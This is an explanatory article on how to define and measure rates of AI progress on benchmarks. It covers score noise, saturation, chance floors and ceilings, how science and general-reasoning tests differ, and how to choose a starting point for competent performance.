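# Defining and measuring rates of progress on AI benchmarks

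## What a benchmark score shows and how it changes over time

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed rule for marking the answers, which researchers use to score successive AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, photographs to label or software bugs to fix. ImageNet, probably the best-known benchmark in computer vision, contains over 14 million images, and a program's score is the share it labels correctly. GPQA Diamond, now a common test for language models, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Because the tasks stay the same, scores from 2023 and 2026 seem comparable, and the difference between them can look like a rate of progress.

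### From answers to a score

Most scores are simple averages. Usually a program, but sometimes another language model, marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so 150 right answers out of 198 give a score of 75.8%. Some evaluators put each question to the model several times and average over all the attempts. Liquid AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a page of test documentation, describes asking every question five times and reporting the share of the 990 answers that are correct.

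A benchmark score depends on how the test is run as well as on its questions. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which joins nine national governments and the European Union, calls these other factors the "evaluation protocol". The protocol covers which items the evaluators include, how they format the prompts, how they query the model and how they mark its responses.

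The frontier score is the best score that any eligible system has reached on a benchmark by a given date, so it never falls. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) describes how the AI Index, Stanford's yearly survey of the field, tracked this score across about 50 benchmarks and checked whether any system had beaten the previous year's best on each. The frontier score also tends to be slightly too high, because it is the maximum of many noisy results and noise is more likely to have raised the top result than lowered it.

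### Floor, ceiling and the rescaled score

The chance floor is the score that blind guessing earns. It is 25% on questions with four options and close to zero on questions with free-form answers. The ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could get. It is nominally 100% but often lower in practice, because some questions have a wrong answer key or no right answer. NIST, the US standards agency, estimated how difficult each GPQA Diamond question was for 22 language models. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026, suggests using such estimates to find questions that may be faulty.

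Even an audit may not establish a benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. Roughly 30% of the tasks were broken, according to *The Automated Understudy* by Notes from the Circus. Frontier models had already reached 80.3%, above the ceiling of about 70% that would apply if broken tasks were impossible to pass. A model may pass a broken task because its checks are too lax or because the model saw the answer in training.

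To put tests with different floors and ceilings on one footing, one can restate a score as the share of the usable range that it covers:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Suppose a science quiz has four options per question and a wrong answer key on 5% of the questions, so its floor is 25% and its ceiling is 95%. A model that scores 60% has a rescaled score of (60 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 35/70, or 50%. If nobody had noticed the wrong keys, the rescaled score would have been 35/75, or about 47%, which is a small error. The same mistake matters more near the ceiling. A model that scores 94% has a rescaled score of 69/70, or about 99%, but a reader who assumes a ceiling of 100% would calculate 92% and expect further progress that isn't possible.

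### The standard error

If the authors of a test had written a different 198 questions of the same kind, the same model would have scored a little differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in just this way, as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. Ordinary sampling theory then gives the standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool:

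SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

Here s is the score as a fraction and n the number of questions. A band of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score should contain the true value about 95% of the time. For a model at 80% on a test of 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) = 0.028, or 2.8 points, and the band runs from about 74% to 86%. The same sum for other scores on such a test gives:

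| Score | Standard error (points) | 95% band (± points) | Gap between two models that exceeds noise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.1 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 2.8 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| 95% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The right-hand column applies to two models with nearly equal scores when only their totals are known. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE_A² + SE_B²). At scores near 90%, the gap needed to tell the models apart is 5.9 points, so a new record four points above the old one may not be an advance. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, since they tend to get the same questions wrong. If their results correlate at 0.5, the gap needed falls to 4.2 points. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for such comparisons, reports that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even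 with a few thousand questions. Rescaling the score increases the error, because both are divided by the same range. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, an error of 2.8 points becomes 3.8.

Published standard errors for GPQA Diamond roughly match the formula. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations, reports 2.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro at a score of about 85%, which matches the formula. For Mistral Large 2407, which scores near 50%, it reports 2.7 points where the formula gives 3.6. Repeated attempts at each question would explain the difference. But repeats don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In an example from Miller where question difficulty is spread evenly, they remove at most two thirds of the total variance. At a score of 90%, treating five attempts at 198 questions as 990 separate questions would give a standard error of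 under 1 point, which is far too small.

The simple standard error, which treats questions as independent, is also too small when questions are related. In reading tests with many questions on each passage, a model that misreads a passage gets several questions wrong together. Miller found that the true standard error on one such test, DROP, was three times the simple one.

The right error bar also depends on the claim. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions of the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. The simple formula suits generalized accuracy but gives error bars that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. The narrower error bar for benchmark accuracy can be used to claim that the record on GPQA Diamond went up, but not that models got better at graduate science.

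The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. A model that answers all 198 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that its true accuracy is certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Among other methods, they recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927 that is more reliable near 0% and 100%. For 198 correct answers out of 198, it runs from about 98% to 100%. This matters for measuring progress because scores are near 100% at the end of a benchmark's history, and near 0% at the beginning when the chance floor is near zero.

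All of this concerns how well a model does on questions of a given kind, not what skill the questions measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes going from "passed 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability" as a larger leap, and adding questions does not make it smaller. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) objected to this reading of ImageNet and of GLUE, a set of language tests, because many researchers took the best scores on them as steps toward general ability. They accept that such tests are useful but argue that any finite set of tasks is too specific to support the general claim. If they are right, a rate of progress is primarily a rate on one test.

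### The S-shaped history

The best score on a benchmark usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. At first, every system scores close to what random guessing would achieve. Then the best score rises steeply. On SWE-bench Pro, it went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or about 7 points a month. Near the maximum, the curve flattens again. The best ImageNet score was 91% in 2021 and rose by 0.1 point in 2022. Evaluators then call the benchmark saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models from one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction.

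The flattening would happen even if the models improved at a perfectly steady pace. Imagine 100 tasks in order of difficulty, a few very easy, most of them middling, a few very hard, and a series of models that gain the same amount of ability every month. The early gains carry them past one or two easy tasks a month. When they reach the crowded middle, the same monthly gain brings a dozen. After that only the hard tasks remain, so the gain brings one or two again, and finally none, because no score can pass the ceiling. The steep middle is thus no proof that progress sped up, and the flat top is no proof that it slowed down. (Researchers usually model this shape with a logistic curve.)

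Near 0% and 100%, benchmark scores stop showing real differences between models. Epoch AI notes that a really bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, while a really good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Changing the unit does not recover the lost information. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, released two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little evidence for setting an upper bound on its ability. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical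 artifact.

### Why people want a rate, and what they must fix first

Forecasters, safety teams and investors all have uses for measured rates of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, rejects this use because the tasks are unrealistic and the human comparison group is small and biased. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that three leading companies have written rates of progress into their safety policies. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research refers to double the expected rate of progress, OpenAI's to a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and Google DeepMind's to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Benchmark results have also affected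 funding. A poor showing on a US defence agency's speech benchmark in 1987 helped cause a long shortage of AI funding, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The current financial concern is whether the leading developers can stay far enough ahead of their rivals to pay for their data centres, one of the questions in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026).

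Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply such a threshold. They proposed raising an alarm when a company's models improve at least five times as fast as trend for at least three months, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, they measured improvement from a model released 134 days earlier and got about 44 index points a year, or 2.7 times the trend. Starting from a model released 61 days earlier instead gives about 54 points a year, or 3.3 times the trend. Both estimates are below the threshold, but changing the starting model alone raised the estimate by nearly a quarter.

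A "rate of progress" has a definite meaning only once someone has specified a start, an end, a unit, a set of systems and a set of test conditions. There is no standard yet for making these choices, and NIST lists valid ways to measure improvement over time among the things practitioners still need.

- Without a stated start, years that the frontier spent at the chance floor drag down any average speed.
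- Without a stated end, years at the ceiling do the same, and every benchmark seems to slow down as it ages.
- The unit matters because a rise from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the errors and a rise from 85% to 95% removes two thirds, though both are ten points; and if scores can only rank models, as the essay *General capability* suggests, no unit taken straight from them gives a speed.
- The set of systems decides whose record counts, for example whether unreleased models qualify, and which date goes with each score.
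- The test conditions, meaning the prompts, tools, number of attempts and marking rules, have to stay comparable from one model to the next, or the rate will include changes in the testing as well as in the models.

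## How science tests and general reasoning tests differ

The questions in a science test require knowledge and methods from the natural sciences. A general reasoning test is meant to require no specialist knowledge, so that a solver can work out each answer from what is on the page or screen. The examples below are three science tests (GPQA Diamond, FrontierScience and the science questions of Humanity's Last Exam) and two families of general reasoning tests (ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard).

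### The science tests

Of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, 93 are in chemistry, 86 in physics and only 19 in biology. An invented question in its style would describe an organic compound and two reagents, and ask which of four molecules they produce. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a paper on software for running benchmarks, reports that experts in the relevant field score about 65% and non-experts with web access about 34%. Rescaled so that random guessing, which would get 25%, counts as 0% and full marks as 100%, these scores are 53% and 12%. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the expert baseline at 70%. The two expert figures may come from different sets of questions, since Diamond is a subset of the full 448-question GPQA. Anyone claiming that a model has outperformed experts should therefore state which figure they are using.

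OpenAI researchers built FrontierScience because models had nearly saturated the older science tests. Former medallists and coaches from the international science olympiads wrote its Olympiad part. In one of their problems, cells treated with a drug produce shorter RNA than expected from a certain gene, but mostly full-length RNA when experimenters add a second drug. The solver has to name the process behind the change, which is how fast the enzyme RNA polymerase moves along the gene.

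PhD-level scientists wrote the Research part. Each problem is a piece of a research project and should take a specialist at least three to five hours. In one, the solver must derive how certain waves cross the magnetic field in a plasma whose electrons have different temperatures along and across the field. A language model marks each answer against a list of separate criteria worth 10 points in total, and the pass mark is 7. Wang and colleagues did not measure human performance on either part. They point out that the Research problems are so specialised that each may need a different kind of expert to solve it.

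Humanity's Last Exam covers dozens of subjects and, according to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), emphasises mathematics, so anyone who wants a rate for science has to separate the science questions from the total. One public sample question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Some questions include an image, and the answers are either multiple choice or short text.

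### The general reasoning tests

François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in 2019. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and draw the result for a new grid. In an easy task from the original version, ARC-AGI-1, the rule may be that objects fall. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task from the next version, in which the solver crops the grid to a framed area, resizes the coloured shapes and fits each into the hole that matches it. The tasks need only elementary ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

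ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 text tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks contributed by hundreds of researchers. *Chain of Code* (2023) gives object counting, multi-step arithmetic and movie recommendation as examples. A counting question might list someone's belongings and ask how many are fruit. The successor to BIG-Bench Hard, *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), replaces each task with a much harder one that tests a similar skill, so a counting question would still involve counting but with more to keep track of.

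| Test | Items | Answer format | Chance floor | Scoring rule | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | One of four options | 25% | Letter must match | Experts in the field 65% or 70%; non-experts with web access 34% |
| FrontierScience Olympiad | 100 public | Number, formula or phrase | Near 0% | A model checks that the answer is equivalent | None |
| FrontierScience Research | 60 public | Long written answer | Near 0% | A model gives up to 10 points; 7 is a pass | None |
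| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 in all subjects | Options or short text | Low, but above 0% | A model compares the answer with the key | Specialists wrote and reviewed the questions; no common panel |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 public, 100 semi-private, 100 private (evaluation sets) | Coloured grid | Near 0% | Grid must match | Two testers, 97% and 98% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 semi-private, 120 private | Coloured grid | Near 0% | Grid must match | Members of the public: at least two solved each task; 66% of attempts succeeded |
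| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 public, 55 semi-private, 55 private | Series of moves | Near 0% | Number of moves compared with a human's, then squared | Members of the public: at least two of ten finished each game |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 in 23 tasks | Options or exact short text | Differs by task, e.g. 50% or 6% | Share correct | Average human rater on each task |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 23 tasks | Differs by task | Differs by task | Adjusted harmonic mean of the task scores | The BIG-Bench Hard baseline does not carry over |

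"Semi-private" means that the organisers do not publish the tasks but do send them to companies' models over the internet, so the tasks could leak.

### Answer formats and floors

Multiple choice gives credit for partial knowledge. A model that knows half the answers on GPQA Diamond and guesses the rest scores 62.5% on average, or 75% if it can rule out two of the four options on each question it doesn't know. On a test with free answers, the same model would score about 50%. On ARC, a grid with one wrong cell scores zero, and guessing almost never works because even a three-by-three grid in ten colours can be filled in a billion ways. All else equal, scores on a multiple-choice test should start rising earlier and rise more gently.

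The chance floor, the score expected from random guessing, varies across the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists one task with two options per question, where guessing scores 50%, and another with 18, where it scores under 6%. A rescaled score for the whole test should use the average of the task floors, weighted the same way as the task scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the floor depends on the share of multiple-choice questions. If a quarter of the questions had five options each, guessing would score 5% on the whole test.

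Programs can score points without reasoning even on a test where random guessing would score almost nothing. The winning program in the 2020 ARC-AGI-1 competition scored 20%, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Chollet and colleagues report that that year's entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, and they designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist this brute-force approach. They also treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, although random guessing would score almost nothing. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers aimed for levels that random play wins at most once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for the introductory level.

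### Scoring rules that bend the curve

Three of the tests have scoring rules that can greatly change how fast progress appears. On FrontierScience Research, an answer that earns 6 points counts the same as one that earns none. Models could improve steadily from 2 points to 6 without raising the benchmark score, and then appear to improve suddenly.

On ARC-AGI-3, the score for a completed level is roughly the square of the ratio of human moves to model moves. A cap limits the extra credit for beating the human, and later levels count for more. A model that needs ten times as many moves as the human gets 1%, one that needs four times as many gets about 6%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. Going from four times to twice adds 19 points, and going from twice to equal adds 75, although each step halves the number of moves. A model could finish every level of every game and still score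 about 6% if it used four times as many moves as the human. Much of the improvement in scores on this test may therefore come from models doing more efficiently what they can already do.

BIG-Bench Extra Hard combines its task scores with a harmonic mean, which a single weak task can lower sharply. Suppose a model scores 60% on 22 tasks and 2% on the last. Its ordinary average is 57.5%, but its harmonic mean is only 27%. If the weak task improves to 20%, the ordinary average gains less than a point while the harmonic mean doubles to 55%. BIG-Bench Extra Hard uses an adjusted version because one score of zero would make a plain harmonic mean zero. The harmonic mean is intended to reward consistent ability across tasks, but a rapid rise in it may come from improvement on one weak task.

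### Broad knowledge and new rules

The questions on a science test draw on many separate facts and methods, which a model can pick up one at a time, so scores should rise fairly smoothly. General reasoning tasks that need a new rule share one difficulty, so a method that overcomes it may raise the score on many of them at once. ARC-AGI-1 fits this account. Chollet and colleagues report that language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024 while the best scores stayed around 34%. Scores then rose quickly with methods that let a system adapt to each task during the test. But one benchmark is weak evidence for a general rule, and smaller advances in method may well have produced similar jumps on science tests.

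Test authors also choose their questions differently. Phan and colleagues rejected any question that leading models could answer. Wang and colleagues discarded or revised problems that OpenAI's internal models solved, so they expect their test to be somewhat biased against OpenAI's models. BIG-Bench Hard contains only tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater (*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, 2023). Scores on such tests start low partly because of this selection. Some of the early rise in scores may be easy to achieve, because the models used for filtering will have failed a few questions by chance.

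### What "human level" means on each test

The human baseline for GPQA is an average over specialists. The usual claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks refers to what a group of people can solve collectively. The organisers tested 407 members of the public in person and paid them \$115 to \$150 per session, plus \$5 for each correct task.

Participants worked alone in 90-minute sessions of at most 34 people. Between two and ten people attempted each task, and the test included only tasks that at least two of them solved, so the 100% figure follows from how the tasks were selected. People succeeded in 66% of individual attempts, which is close to the experts' average on GPQA.

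Group results are high even when individuals often fail. If ten people each had an independent 66% chance of solving a task, at least two would succeed on more than 99.9% of tasks. *H-ARC* (2024) had about ten people recruited online try each public ARC-AGI-1 task, and 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. On ARC-AGI-3, the standard for each level comes from a somewhat better than typical player among those who completed it, so people who gave up don't count. A model that scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2 would match the average attempt by a member of the public but fall 34 points short of the group standard.

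### Whether science and reasoning are separate

Researchers do not agree on which benchmarks test science and which test general reasoning. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, sorted 52 benchmarks into seven types and put GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and BIG-Bench Hard in the same one, "reasoning with general knowledge". A science question usually requires both knowing a fact and reasoning in steps, and a total score doesn't show which of these a model failed at.

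Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, tried to separate scientific knowledge from reasoning. Their benchmark has 144 pairs of science problems, and the two problems in each pair need the same steps but different knowledge. In one pair, the physics problem gives the amount, temperature and volume of a gas and asks for its pressure, and the chemistry problem gives the concentration and dissociation constant of a weak acid and asks for its pH. To solve either, you recall a formula, insert the values and calculate. A language model wrote the partner problems and three models checked them. Two annotators with PhDs reviewed a sample of 50 candidate pairs and mostly agreed with the models' verdicts.

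The researchers then compared five reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with standard counterparts. In two cases the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. They looked for pairs of problems in which the reasoning version solved at least one problem that the standard version had missed. They attributed a gain on both problems to better reasoning and a gain on only one to knowledge. Of the 69 pairs with a gain, 63 (91.3%, 95% interval 82.3% to 96.0%) had it on only one problem. The result covers only procedural problems of three to five steps, and the researchers leave open whether it extends to longer or open-ended work.

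The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it would have been even higher if each model's gains had fallen on problems at random. In that case, about 97% of the pairs with a gain would have had it on only one problem, and about two pairs would have had gains on both, compared with the actual six. The gains could plausibly be random, since gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the two comparisons that only switched reasoning on or off (21 gains and 20 losses for Qwen3-32B, and 8 gains and 9 losses for Gemini 2.0 Flash).

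The measure also counts some reasoning gains as knowledge. A model can gain on both problems in a pair only if its standard counterpart failed both, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the counterparts, already solved 61.5% of the problems. Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that effects like this make their figure an upper bound. Errors in the answer key also raise the figure, because they can hide a gain on one problem in a pair. One of the sample pairs in the paper's appendix appears to have such an error. The experiment shows that gains on one science problem seldom carried over to its partner, but it can't establish that knowledge was the cause.

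In the same paper, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini beat GPT-4o-mini by 19.2 points on GPQA Diamond (56.1% against 36.9%) but trailed it by 24.7 points on IsoSci (36.8% against 61.5%). The paper concludes that the choice of benchmark determines whether reasoning models look better at science. That may be right, but the test conditions could have contributed. In physics, o3-mini scored 65.1% on GPQA Diamond but only 43.6% on MMLU-STEM, even though MMLU-STEM questions are generally easier and GPT-4o-mini did far better on them than on GPQA. A limit on answer length cut off some responses, but only 12 of o3-mini's 288 responses on IsoSci were invalid, which could account for at most about 4 of the 24.7 points. Problems with reading the model's final answers could also have lowered its scores.

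Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, found a clearer benefit from reasoning. They wrote 1,125 questions based on real research projects and compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3.1, which they describe as sharing its base model. R1 did better in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. In judging whether a molecule meets a well-known set of criteria for oral drugs, R1 was 100% accurate and V3.1 was 65% accurate. These questions are closer to research practice than IsoSci's, so each result may hold for its own kind of problem.

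Scores also vary widely within science, even within a single field. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 85% on questions from Song and colleagues about planning how to synthesise a molecule, but 23% on their questions about working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data.

Knowledge also affects results on general reasoning tests. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 correctly referred to the colours of an ARC puzzle, although the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. Practice on similar puzzles can let a model recall familiar rules instead of inferring new ones, so the foundation deliberately made the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones.

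Researchers also disagree about whether ARC-AGI-3 mainly measures reasoning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. The foundation disagrees, citing a game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a purpose-built harness, through the same interface. This result doesn't settle the question, because a harness can do some of the perceiving for the model.

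Since the categories overlap, a difference in the rate of progress between one science test and one reasoning test could have several causes. GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 differ in subject, answer format, chance floor and human baseline. Other pairs differ in fewer ways. FrontierScience Olympiad covers the same subjects as GPQA Diamond in a different answer format, and the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench Hard use the same format as GPQA Diamond but require a different amount of specialist knowledge. FrontierScience Olympiad and ARC-AGI-2 both require free-form answers and have a chance floor near zero, so they allow a fairer comparison between science and the inference of new rules.

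## Defining the start: first competent performance

To measure how quickly models mastered a benchmark, one needs the date of their first competent performance, which is the earliest date on which the frontier score clears a low bar. Anyone measuring the rate should state the bar before looking at the scores, or they may choose one that gives the answer they expected. Five starting points are common or seem natural: the benchmark's publication date, the first score reliably above chance, a fixed rescaled score such as 10%, the level of an untrained human, and the best result in the benchmark's own paper.

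The publication date is the easiest starting point to find, but it records when the test was finished, not what models could do. The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010. Programs could name five of 1,000 categories for each image, so random guessing would have scored 0.5%. The best entry that year scored 71.8%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). A rate measured from 2010 therefore leaves out most of the rise above chance. If a test is far too hard when it is published, a rate measured from that date instead includes a long period when models score no better than chance.

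### Scores above chance

A statistical test can show when a model does better than guessing. On the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a guesser averages 25%, with a standard error of 3.1 points. The 95% bar is 1.96 standard errors above the floor:

25% + 1.96 × 3.1% = 31%

In whole questions, a model needs at least 62 right answers (31.3%), which a guesser would get less than 3% of the time. But the frontier score is the best of many results. If 20 systems all guessed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them reached 62. Raising the bar to 68 right answers, or about 34%, brings that risk below 5%. Running the top system a second time also works, since a guesser would pass twice less than once in a thousand tries. (A repeat doesn't help with a program that always picks the same letter, because its score won't change.)

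Models can also score below the floor. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, so a model can score below 25% on GPQA Diamond even if it can solve some of the questions. A later model might cross the bar just by following the format.

A model can beat chance while being far from competent. A model that knew none of the answers on GPQA Diamond, but could rule out one wrong option on three quarters of the questions, would average 31.25%. A model that knew 17 answers and guessed the other 181 would average about the same. Both averages are below the 34% that non-experts score with web access.

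The score needed to show above-chance performance also falls as a test gets longer. With 10,000 four-option questions, 26% is enough. On tests where guessing almost never succeeds, such as ARC-AGI, a single right answer is enough. A score above chance is evidence that a model isn't guessing, but the skill needed to reach it depends on the test's length and format.

### A fixed share of the range

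A threshold of 10% on the rescaled score requires the same share of the usable range on every test. With a ceiling of 100%, the threshold is a raw score of 32.5% on GPQA Diamond and 10% on ARC-AGI-2. On Humanity's Last Exam, 24% of the questions are multiple choice with at least five options, so guessing scores at most 4.8% and the threshold is at most 14.3%.

The bar for competence changes if the benchmark's ceiling is wrong. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam. If no model could get credit on those questions, the ceiling would be 84.6% and the bar would fall to 12.8%. The best model in their first results, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 13.4% on the text-only questions, which is just enough to count as competent if the ceiling is lowered, but not otherwise.

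Ten percent is an arbitrary threshold and does not represent the same skill on every test. Models will reach it early on a benchmark with a few very easy questions, even if no model can answer the rest. Still, the threshold doesn't depend on the number of questions or on which people happened to take the test.

### The level of an untrained human

AI Impacts, a group that researches the history and future of AI, measured how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives a figure of over 30 years. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player in 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 49 years, from a program with a beginner's rating in 1957 to one rated above any human in 2006.

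On ImageNet, programs took only 3 years to go from untrained to trained human level. To find the untrained level, five people from AI Impacts and their circle of friends labelled images. They scored between 74% and 89%, and AI Impacts used the median, 81%. AlexNet, a neural network, passed it in 2012 with 84.7%. The trained level came from two annotators who had studied the categories, the better of whom labelled 94.9% of the images correctly. A Microsoft program beat that in 2015.

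The 3-year figure depends on the choice of beginner. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took its question from AI Impacts, sets the beginner's bar at about twice the human error rate and dates that level to 2013, which leaves 2 years to reach 5.1%. It also gives the 2011 contest winner an error rate of 26%, which matches the weakest of AI Impacts' five volunteers. If AI Impacts had used that volunteer as its beginner, the answer would have been 4 years.

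This comparison of Go with ImageNet also assumes that the human range is equally wide in both. In Go it stretches from someone who has barely learned the game to the best player in the world, but in ImageNet only from a patient amateur to an annotator who had practised on a few hundred images. Some of the tenfold difference in time surely comes from this difference in range, so the tenfold figure doesn't show that image recognition progressed ten times as fast.

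The same problem affects current tests. Non-experts with web access score 12% on GPQA Diamond after rescaling, while members of the public succeed in 66% of attempts on ARC-AGI-2. Using untrained human performance as the bar would therefore put the start near the bottom of the scale for GPQA Diamond and two thirds of the way up for ARC-AGI-2.

### The first published baseline

Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model software, used another starting point in its charts for *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023). It took the best result in each benchmark's own paper as the start and human performance as the goal, and rescaled every later score X:

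(X − human) / |start − human|

The start is then −1 and human performance is 0. Suppose a paper reports a best model score of 40% and a human score of 90%. A later model that scores 65% gets −0.5, halfway between the start and human performance. If the paper had also included a stronger model that scored 60%, the same 65% would get −0.83.

The method makes it easy to put many tests on one chart, but it assumes that each test's original paper included the best model available. It also treats the gap between baseline and human performance as equal on every test. Where that gap is only 5 points, an error of 2 points is 40% of the scale. Contextual AI notes that GLUE saturated within a year of its introduction. The strength of the models in the original paper partly determines how steep such a rise looks on the chart.

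The best score reported in a benchmark's paper may differ between versions. In the preprint for Humanity's Last Exam, it is o3-mini's 13.4%. The version published in *Nature* a year later, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), omits o3-mini and adds models released after the benchmark, the best of which is GPT-5 at 25.3%. Applied literally, Contextual AI's rule would give a starting score nearly twice as high for the *Nature* version as for the preprint.

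### When authors remove the questions that models can answer

A low first score may result from the choice of questions. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, generated 200 multiple-choice questions and kept the 100 that models found hardest. It calls this "a standard move in benchmark design". Selecting hard questions usefully delays saturation, but it makes the first score a poor measure of what models could do at the time.

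Humanity's Last Exam required contributors to try each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview as well. A free-form question passed this strict filter only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, of which 2,500 became the public test.

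The four main filtering models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished test. Three of them scored below 4.8%, the expected score from random guessing if every multiple-choice question had five options. The *Nature* version describes the low scores as "partially by design" and small movements near zero as weak evidence of progress. It attributes the scores above zero to randomness in the models' answers.

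Removing the questions a model already solves can make later progress look faster, as an invented example shows. Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions. A model always solves 500 of them, solves another 300 one time in five, and never solves the other 200. Its expected score is 56%. The test's developers run it once and drop every question it gets right, which leaves about 240 of the middle group and all 200 that it never solves. When they run the same model again, it scores about 11%. A better model that solves the middle group three times in five would score 68% on the full pool, a gain of 12 points, but 33% on the filtered test, a gain of 22 points. The filter lowers the starting score and nearly doubles the measured gain, although the improvement in the model is the same.

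Treating the filtering run as the first data point makes the model appear to improve from 0% to 11% when it hasn't changed. *Phantom Gains* (2026), a paper on measuring whether models improve themselves, avoids this error. It chose mathematics problems by how often a model solved them in 8 attempts, then measured every problem again with 128 new attempts and used only the new results as the baseline.

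The pool of rejected questions for Humanity's Last Exam isn't a random sample, so one can't calculate what the models would have scored without the filter. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) compared scores with and without a filter in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They took existing language tests and removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer from a chosen model's internal representation of the text. On MNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, most of their 18 models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

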